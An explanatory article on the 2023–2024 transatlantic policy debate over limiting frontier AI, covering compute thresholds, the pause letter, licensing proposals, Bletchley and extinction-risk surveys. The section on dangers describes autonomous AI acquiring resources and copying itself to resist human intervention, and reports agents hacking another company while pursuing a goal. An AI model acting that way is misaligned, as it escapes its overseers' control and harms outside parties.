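# The Transatlantic Debate on Restricting Advanced AI Research, and US Policy Deliberation in 2024

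## What a limit on AI research would restrict, and how it is measured

Since 2023 the United States and its allies have argued over whether to limit the development of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Supporters of limits fear that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, or that humans could lose the ability to correct or stop them. Opponents doubt the danger, or expect that rivals such as China would continue developing them anyway. Much of the early debate led to decisions in 2024, when the European Union adopted its AI Act and California's legislature passed a safety bill that the governor vetoed.

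The debate is usually about whether democracies should restrict AI "research", a word that covers four different activities. A scientist can publish an idea, such as a better training method. A company can train a large model, use it internally, for instance to write code for the next model, and release it, either as a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most proposals would restrict training or release but not publication.

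The two main legal texts of the period apply at different stages of a model's development. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about very large training runs, including planned ones. The European AI Act mostly concerns models on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory falls outside the definition.

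### From a reporting duty to a ban

The possible limits run from paperwork to prohibition.

| Limit | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Training or testing a large model without telling the government |
| Required testing | Releasing a model before running certain safety tests on it |
| Liability | Nothing in advance, but the developer pays if the model causes harm |
| Licensing | Training or releasing a model without official permission |
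| Compute cap | Training any model with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Pause (moratorium) | Training models above some level, for a fixed time or until conditions are met |
| Permanent ban | Ever building a given kind of system, such as one that surpasses humans in most fields |

The ranking is rough, because ruinous liability could deter a company more than a licence that is easy to get. But there is a real break in the middle of the table, between liability and licensing, where the decision to go ahead passes from the company to the government.

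*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposes milder restrictions, including safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements. It treats licences for release, and possibly for development, as one option. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more severe limit, a pause triggered by a set amount of computing power.

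### Counting the arithmetic

A limit needs a rule for which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

This total is different from the speed of a chip, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car travels; operations per second would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

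Nobody has to watch the chips to get a decent estimate. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

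Take Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure. A single A100 at full speed would need almost four thousand years to do that much arithmetic. The figure is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but only 38 percent of the threshold in the American order, which was 10^26.

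Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on which of its parameters are counted. Some models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any given token. *ÜberWeb* counts only the active ones and arrives at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the European threshold. Counting all 400 billion gives about 4 × 10^25, far above it. The lower figure is closer to the work the chips actually do. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that no policy of the time specified which count to use, and recommended counting every expert because the model's performance depends on all of them.

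A limit must also specify which stages of development count. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of text and then refine it. The EU counts all computation up to release, including what is used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that in 2024 fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent more computation, and that re-measuring every refined version would create too much paperwork.

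### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for using compute as the measure rests largely on timing and convenience. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, observe that developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because using tens of thousands of chips requires planning. A legal duty based on compute can therefore begin before the model exists, when its capabilities cannot yet be tested. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training.

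Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or training data. Because compute is expensive, a limit based on it also avoids restricting small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates leave out staff and failed experiments and assume a chip rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, so the true cost is higher. Few universities or start-ups can afford it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry now produces over 90 percent of notable AI models, and that the frontier is concentrating in a small number of organisations.

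Training compute is linked to danger through "scaling laws", the observation that a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as compute rises. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more scope for harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these links is loose. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they want it used only as an initial filter. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its risks. Regulators use that threshold to choose which platforms to examine, not to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous. What they find should determine what the company has to do.

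### Why critics call it a poor proxy

Hooker, who then headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the filter will fail. Her essay's main evidence is that small models keep improving. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, easily beats BLOOM, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

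Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can still take a lot of compute. By *ÜberWeb*'s figures, Qwen3-1.7B took more than twice the compute of Llama-3.2-3B, a model nearly twice its size, because its developer used four times as much text.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held, a result that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The standard reply is that the largest training runs reach any given ability first, so monitoring them gives time to prepare before everyone else catches up. That is a decent argument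 for a reporting duty, but a much weaker one for a cap meant to keep an ability from existing at all.

Limits on training compute also miss compute spent after training. Hooker cites estimates, as do Heim and Koessler, that techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or giving it tools can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. A threefold gain would in effect put Llama 3.1 405B over the American threshold, while its official compute count would hardly change. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make the whole approach fail, since a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it if the user pays for enough computing at the time of use. The gains have limits, and a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the computing. But a threshold that counted compute spent after training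 would be far harder to police, because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on how a company built it. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, known as distillation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to stay under a threshold.

Specialised biology models need much less compute than chatbots, so the American order gave them a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded that threshold sixfold without looking clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. The EU has no separate threshold for biology models, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could decide to apply the stricter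 rules to a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, even though that is below the EU's general threshold.

Hooker's complaint that is hardest to answer is that no government had justified its threshold, or explained why it should be 10^26 FLOP rather than half that. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do at a given amount of training compute are poor. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely add or multiply, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Whatever the cause, nobody has shown that anything in particular happens at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

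Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, but they cite her when they concede that compute is a crude proxy. Hooker would keep compute as one measure in a broader index. They disagree about how far to rely on a crude measure, and the answer depends on what exceeding the threshold triggers. A reporting duty that catches a harmless model only creates paperwork, whereas a cap would stop that model from being built and still allow a dangerous one that used less compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) holds that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may proceed, as it would under a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that compute is an indirect measure but supports using it anyway, because tests for dangerous abilities cannot catch failures that nobody has thought of. Although this does not make the proxy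 more accurate, the position makes sense if the danger is very large and wrongly stopping a model is a tolerable loss.

### How many models have crossed the lines

When Hooker wrote in mid-2024, no model in public use met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified 33 at or above 10^25 FLOP. It put two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The total is almost certainly higher today.

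These figures are estimates, often rough ones, because companies increasingly withhold the parameter counts and dataset sizes that outsiders need to apply the formula. Epoch AI often had to infer compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it listed another 22 models that may exceed the European threshold.

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump had revoked the order that contained the threshold. (Companies may still have had to report under the order, since it covered planned training too.)

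Compute thresholds that covered only a few of the largest models in 2024 will probably cover many more within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) expects 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold each year to cover a fixed share of new models. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would also exempt models as capable as the ones that alarmed people a few years earlier. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether the threshold should move up or down.

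### Who can bind whom

In the United States, a president can act alone through an executive order, which directs federal agencies. An order can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. The next president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

A federal statute is more durable, because undoing it takes another statute. The House and Senate must both pass it, and either the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. It can bind companies across the country, create a licensing agency, impose a ban, and override state laws on the same matter (preemption).

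A state can pass its own law if its legislature and governor agree, and the law can reach companies from elsewhere that do business there. This gives California unusual influence over AI, because many of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state. Congress can still preempt California's laws.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which is closer to a US federal statute than to an agency rule. Once the European Parliament and the member governments adopt a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 countries, without national parliaments having to pass it. The Act lets the Commission update the compute threshold without reopening the whole text. It covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The amendments of July 2026 kept that rule, according to the marked-up text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). An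 American developer that sells its model in Europe must therefore follow the Act even if US federal and California law impose no requirements on it.

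## The call for a pause in 2023 and the first government responses

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to immediately halt, "for at least 6 months", the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to cover "all key actors". The letter also called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not agree to a pause quickly.

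The institute expected work on making existing systems safer to continue, and it did not want to stop AI research in general. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This was an ambitious goal for six months, since nobody knew how to prove that a large model met that standard. The letter also listed permanent measures, including new regulators, liability for harm and government tracking of large pools of computing power. It cited human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents for a halt, though none of these had a customer base comparable to ChatGPT's.

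"Pause Giant AI Experiments" took its best argument from OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter said "that point is now."

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatures, and the total later passed 31,000. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a few employees of Google's sister company DeepMind.

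Those who declined to sign the letter had different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with its premise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper on language models the letter cites in its first footnote, objected that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected harm AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused because he thought six months was far too short.

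Altman had a point about the letter's lack of detail. It set no compute threshold and gave no test for whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known whether the pause would apply to its next model. Fortune pointed out that the letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

No major lab announced a pause. About two months after the call, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had become fiercer. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

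By then the institute wanted an indefinite pause, rather than a temporary one, on systems that "significantly exceed" the state of the art. It also wanted governments to audit developers before large training runs and to approve powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Under its proposals, developers could publish the most powerful models openly only if they met strict safety requirements.

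### Agreement about the danger

On 30 May 2023, many of the people who had continued developing advanced AI after the call for a pause signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence that ranks reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. They included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. LeCun, who had shared the award with them, did not sign, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

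Some observers suspected that the warning was advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether it was a marketing ploy. That theory does not fit Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak about the danger. It is harder to dismiss for the executives, because the statement required no action from them and they could sign it while continuing to approve larger training runs.

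Three weeks later, at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, four researchers debated whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in favour. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued against, for different reasons. Bengio thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away and worried about malicious users, while Tegmark argued that nobody could responsibly rule the danger out. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but expected that engineers would not build anything they could not control. Mitchell thought such machines were a long way off and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

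Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion, which makes the final vote about 64 to 36 in favor. LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won because the debate is decided by which side gains support.

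The victory was narrow. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected votes by email, and the number of people who replied is not known. An early count had put support at 61 percent. Commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the official shift exceeded the margin of error. Munk Debates (2023) promoted an article with the claim that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but three percentage points was the net change, which leaves out people whose switches in opposite directions cancelled out.

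Bengio joined the LessWrong discussion to correct a summary of the debate, which had given his estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. He wrote that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop where most people knew little about AI safety.

The motion did not mention a pause, so the vote did not measure support for one. Someone could agree that AI threatens humanity and still oppose limits, for instance because they think a less careful country would continue developing it.

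### Licensing reaches the Senate

Altman had proposed an actual restriction two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. On 16 May 2023 he suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, that the government might require licences and tests for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). An American or global agency would issue the licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He wanted the United States to act first but told the senators that "to be effective we do need something global" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

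Companies rarely ask Congress for a licensing agency, and OpenAI's request invites suspicion because the company could afford to comply more easily than a start-up could. The proposal also left unclear which models would need a licence. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman accepted computing power as a possible threshold but preferred capabilities, and that he was reluctant to name any when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. He eventually gave two examples, manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Tests for such abilities could support a licence to release a finished model. They would be harder to apply to a licence to develop one, because the agency would have to decide before there was a model to test.

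Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with him at the same hearing. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where they could hurt people, while "not regulating the technology itself". Under that approach, a company selling AI for a high-risk use would have to assess its effects, but nobody would need permission to train a model, whatever its size.

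Several senators preferred Altman's proposal for a new federal agency. Pillsbury, a law firm, named the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters. Durbin also said that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

Late that summer, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for a law. According to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, it would have required developers of advanced models to register with a federal agency that could audit the models and issue licences. This went further than Biden's reporting requirement or the voluntary promises of the time, but the two senators did not get it into law.

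Meanwhile Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held private AI Insight Forums where executives, researchers and civil society groups briefed senators. Montgomery told one forum that she did not consider AI an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime. IBM wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead. It also favoured open-source models, arguing that many outside developers would spot dangers that a single company would miss. IBM had a commercial interest in these policies, as OpenAI did in licensing.

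### A cap, a treaty and the companies' alternative

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023), of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, proposed a global ban on training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, rather than a licensing agency that could approve such training. He described this threshold as "around the size of ChatGPT". The only exception would be a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), where scientists from the member countries would study how to control advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.) The plan would have concentrated the most dangerous research in one place without necessarily ending it.

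The United States or Britain would begin with a national cap. It would also build a "kill switch" that let officials order a company to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and would practise using it. In one drill, the government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti hoped to have a treaty ready within six months and most major AI powers signed up within a year.

He had already written the treaty. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set out two thresholds:

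| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | No new duties |
| 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the developer shows that it follows the required safeguards |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, including possession and use |

The treaty's upper threshold is a tenth of the one in the European AI Act and a hundredth of the one in Biden's order. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the treaty's limit. The treaty would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, while the pause letter would only have stopped the training of more powerful models.

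Miotti defends the choice of 10^24 by citing an old forecast that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, and experts who expected human-level AI within a few years. If all of this is right, it is a reason to act quickly, but it does not explain why the line should be at 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25.

The lower threshold of 10^21 operations is even stranger, because Miotti expected most AI development to continue unaffected. At the speed that Heim and Koessler give for an Nvidia A100, a single chip would reach it in under six weeks, so a university laboratory could do so unintentionally. The drafting could also make the treaty cover too little, because it defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while developers mostly train large models with 16-bit numbers or smaller. On a literal reading, much of their computation would not count.

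Enforcement would depend on governments declaring where their large concentrations of chips are. Governments would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Britain and China can each veto a response. The treaty left inspections and the creation of an enforcement agency to future negotiations, a gap that later treaty designs were meant to fill.

Miotti claimed strong public support. In an American poll he cited, 82 percent preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. In a British poll that Control AI commissioned, 74 percent wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. None of the results he lists is about a compute cap or giving up a product people already use.

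The companies proposed another approach, which they called responsible scaling. Under it, a developer keeps training larger models, tests them for dangerous abilities, and stops only if the tests find something that its safeguards cannot handle. Anthropic and ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests AI models, published versions of the idea in September 2023. Responsible scaling avoids many of the problems with using compute as a measure, and it does not require a treaty.

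Tegmark compared the name to "clean coal". Miotti argued against the approach at more length. Tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and companies had often discovered what their models could do long after releasing them. The developer judges its own results and may set its policy aside if it decides a competitor is being reckless, which is a very tempting conclusion in a race. Anthropic also admitted that it did not yet know what safeguards its more dangerous future models would need.

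Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, so Miotti overstates when he writes that these policies need not specify whether a company would pause. He is right that no outsider could hold Anthropic to the promise, and that the company could rewrite it.

The main dispute is about what to do when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Under responsible scaling, training continues until a test shows danger. Miotti would reverse the burden of proof, as regulators do for nuclear reactors, and make developers show that the risk is acceptably low. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk, whereas he concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If regulators applied his standard strictly, they could approve almost nothing in the middle band of the table, and the effective cap would be 10^21.

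### Bletchley

Miotti wrote *Taking control* for the AI Safety Summit that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The timing was good because Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 that week and European negotiators were close to agreeing on the AI Act. In *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*, Andrijanič and Lawler (2023) counted 28 signatories to the summit's declaration, including the United States, the European Union and China, and called the agreement unprecedented.

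The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They also said the companies building the most powerful models had a particular responsibility to test them. The declaration was not legally binding, and it did not set a compute threshold, require licences, call for a pause or mention extinction.

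Miotti had said that an "adequate" summit would agree in principle to limit further scaling, while an "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and let companies govern themselves. By that standard, Bletchley was insufficient. The next summit did take place about six months later, in South Korea, but his treaty was not under discussion.

Andrijanič and Lawler had nearly the opposite complaint. They doubted that frontier models were the most pressing risk and wanted future summits to give more attention to disinformation and biased algorithms. They also noted that the allies all favoured "risk-based" rules without a common understanding of the phrase, even though American and EU officials had already agreed on 65 shared definitions. Poorer countries tended to see AI mainly as a chance for economic growth, which would make a worldwide limit harder to negotiate.

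Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI taskforce, had published an essay that spring urging a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". But in a speech a few days before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He said his government believed in innovation as a matter of principle and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He promised a new AI safety institute to study the models first.

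The second reason is fair, but it depends on having time to learn. The pause letter also started from the fact that nobody understood these systems, including the people who built them, and concluded that the training should stop.

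## Whether the dangers justify limits, as argued in 2024

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, *Science* published the most prominent academic case for limits. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that advanced AI could cause irreversible disasters, and that governments should prepare to halt its development if necessary. The group of 25 included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four academics based in China.

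Their argument starts from the speed of progress. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models tripled, chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods became 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased effective training compute roughly tenfold a year. The group saw no reason for progress to stop at human ability. They wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next.

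### Misuse, loss of control and slow laws

More capable AI could help terrorists and criminals, for instance by making it easier to create a pandemic virus or break into computer systems. In 2024 there was little evidence that AI was already doing so. RAND, an American research institute, had some teams plan biological attacks with a chatbot and others without one. It reported in January 2024 that the chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were, though a test of 2023's chatbots cannot show that later ones will be equally unhelpful. In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) called AI-generated disinformation a present danger but placed AI-assisted pathogens on the horizon. Bengio and his co-authors wanted governments to prepare well before such risks materialised.

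Humans could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score never captures everything they care about. The model can learn to follow its instructions literally without doing what the developers intended. It can also fail in situations that its training data did not cover. In a chatbot, these failures are mostly a nuisance. An autonomous system, which pursues a goal over many steps without supervision, might acquire money, win people's trust or copy itself to other servers, because doing so helps with almost any goal and makes it harder for humans to intervene.

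Humans could also give up control voluntarily, a little at a time. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people do, companies and armies that insist on checking its work may lose to competitors that don't.

LeCun rejected all of this as speculative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. In May 2024 LeCun said that researchers should have some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat before worrying urgently about controlling one much smarter than people.

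He may yet be right that language models will never become superintelligent, but a system that is good at hacking can be dangerous without superintelligence if people leave it unsupervised for long enough. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Their behavior is close to the misdirected goal-seeking that the *Science* paper describes.

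Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. They learned to make cars and medicines safer partly by studying crashes and poisonings. This method fails if the first serious accident cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that countries had taken decades to confront climate change, and feared that decades would be too long for AI. They concluded that preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared.

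They did not quantify either downside, and a bad law can also last for decades. They proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Some campaigners would rather stop the technology while lawmakers catch up. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development, argued in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. However, Congress would first have to pass the pause, and it is slow to legislate.

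### The limits they asked for

The *Science* paper proposed that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, restrict their role in important decisions, and halt their training or release if they showed worrying abilities. Developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risk acceptably low, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. Outside auditors would have access to a model's inner workings from the start of development, and developers would be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Companies and public funders would put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. The proposals did not include an immediate pause or a compute cap, and they were meant to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from unnecessary paperwork.

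Like responsible scaling, the automatic trigger relies on tests that can miss a dangerous ability. Its proponents partly concede this and propose large safety margins, which in practice means restricting some harmless models.

Bender had objected that the pause letter neglected harm AI was already doing, and her objection applied here too. Bengio and his co-authors answered that governments could address both present and future harms, since the two often have similar causes and solutions. They are right about some measures. Audits, incident reports and liability could guard against a catastrophe and also help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. But a compute cap would not help that applicant, because hiring software does not need a frontier model. A legislature with time to pass only one AI law would have to choose between a cap and measures that address present harms.

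### What the risk estimates are worth

In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count, as insurers count car crashes, and no tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting an event that could happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

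The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They sent the survey in October 2023, kept its subject vague in the invitation so as not to attract only worried people, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15 percent of those they contacted responded. Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

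| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Depending on the question's wording, 41 to 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more.

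The median in the table doubled when the question named loss of control of AI, even though this is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Other answers changed even more with the wording. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

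The results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 percent to a similar question. AI researchers who had thought more about the risks also tended to give higher numbers. That could mean the arguments are persuasive, or that worried people spend more time on them.

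The survey is weaker evidence for limits than its extinction figures suggest. When asked what speed of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent of respondents chose a slower speed, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent a faster one. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, which 70 percent wanted society to prioritise more.

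The same group conducted its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a response rate of 10 percent, with 1,580 researchers in the analysis. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled, from 5 to 10 percent. The doubling overstates the change, because people like to answer in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from one to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 26 percent of respondents put the probability at 25 percent or higher.

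Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled. Several of these researchers have given their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as putting the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting it at about 50 percent, without a date. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. The interviewers acknowledge, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out, that they found people through their own contacts and spoke disproportionately to safety staff. The estimates are evidence that serious people inside the companies are frightened, but they do not establish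 what a typical employee believes.

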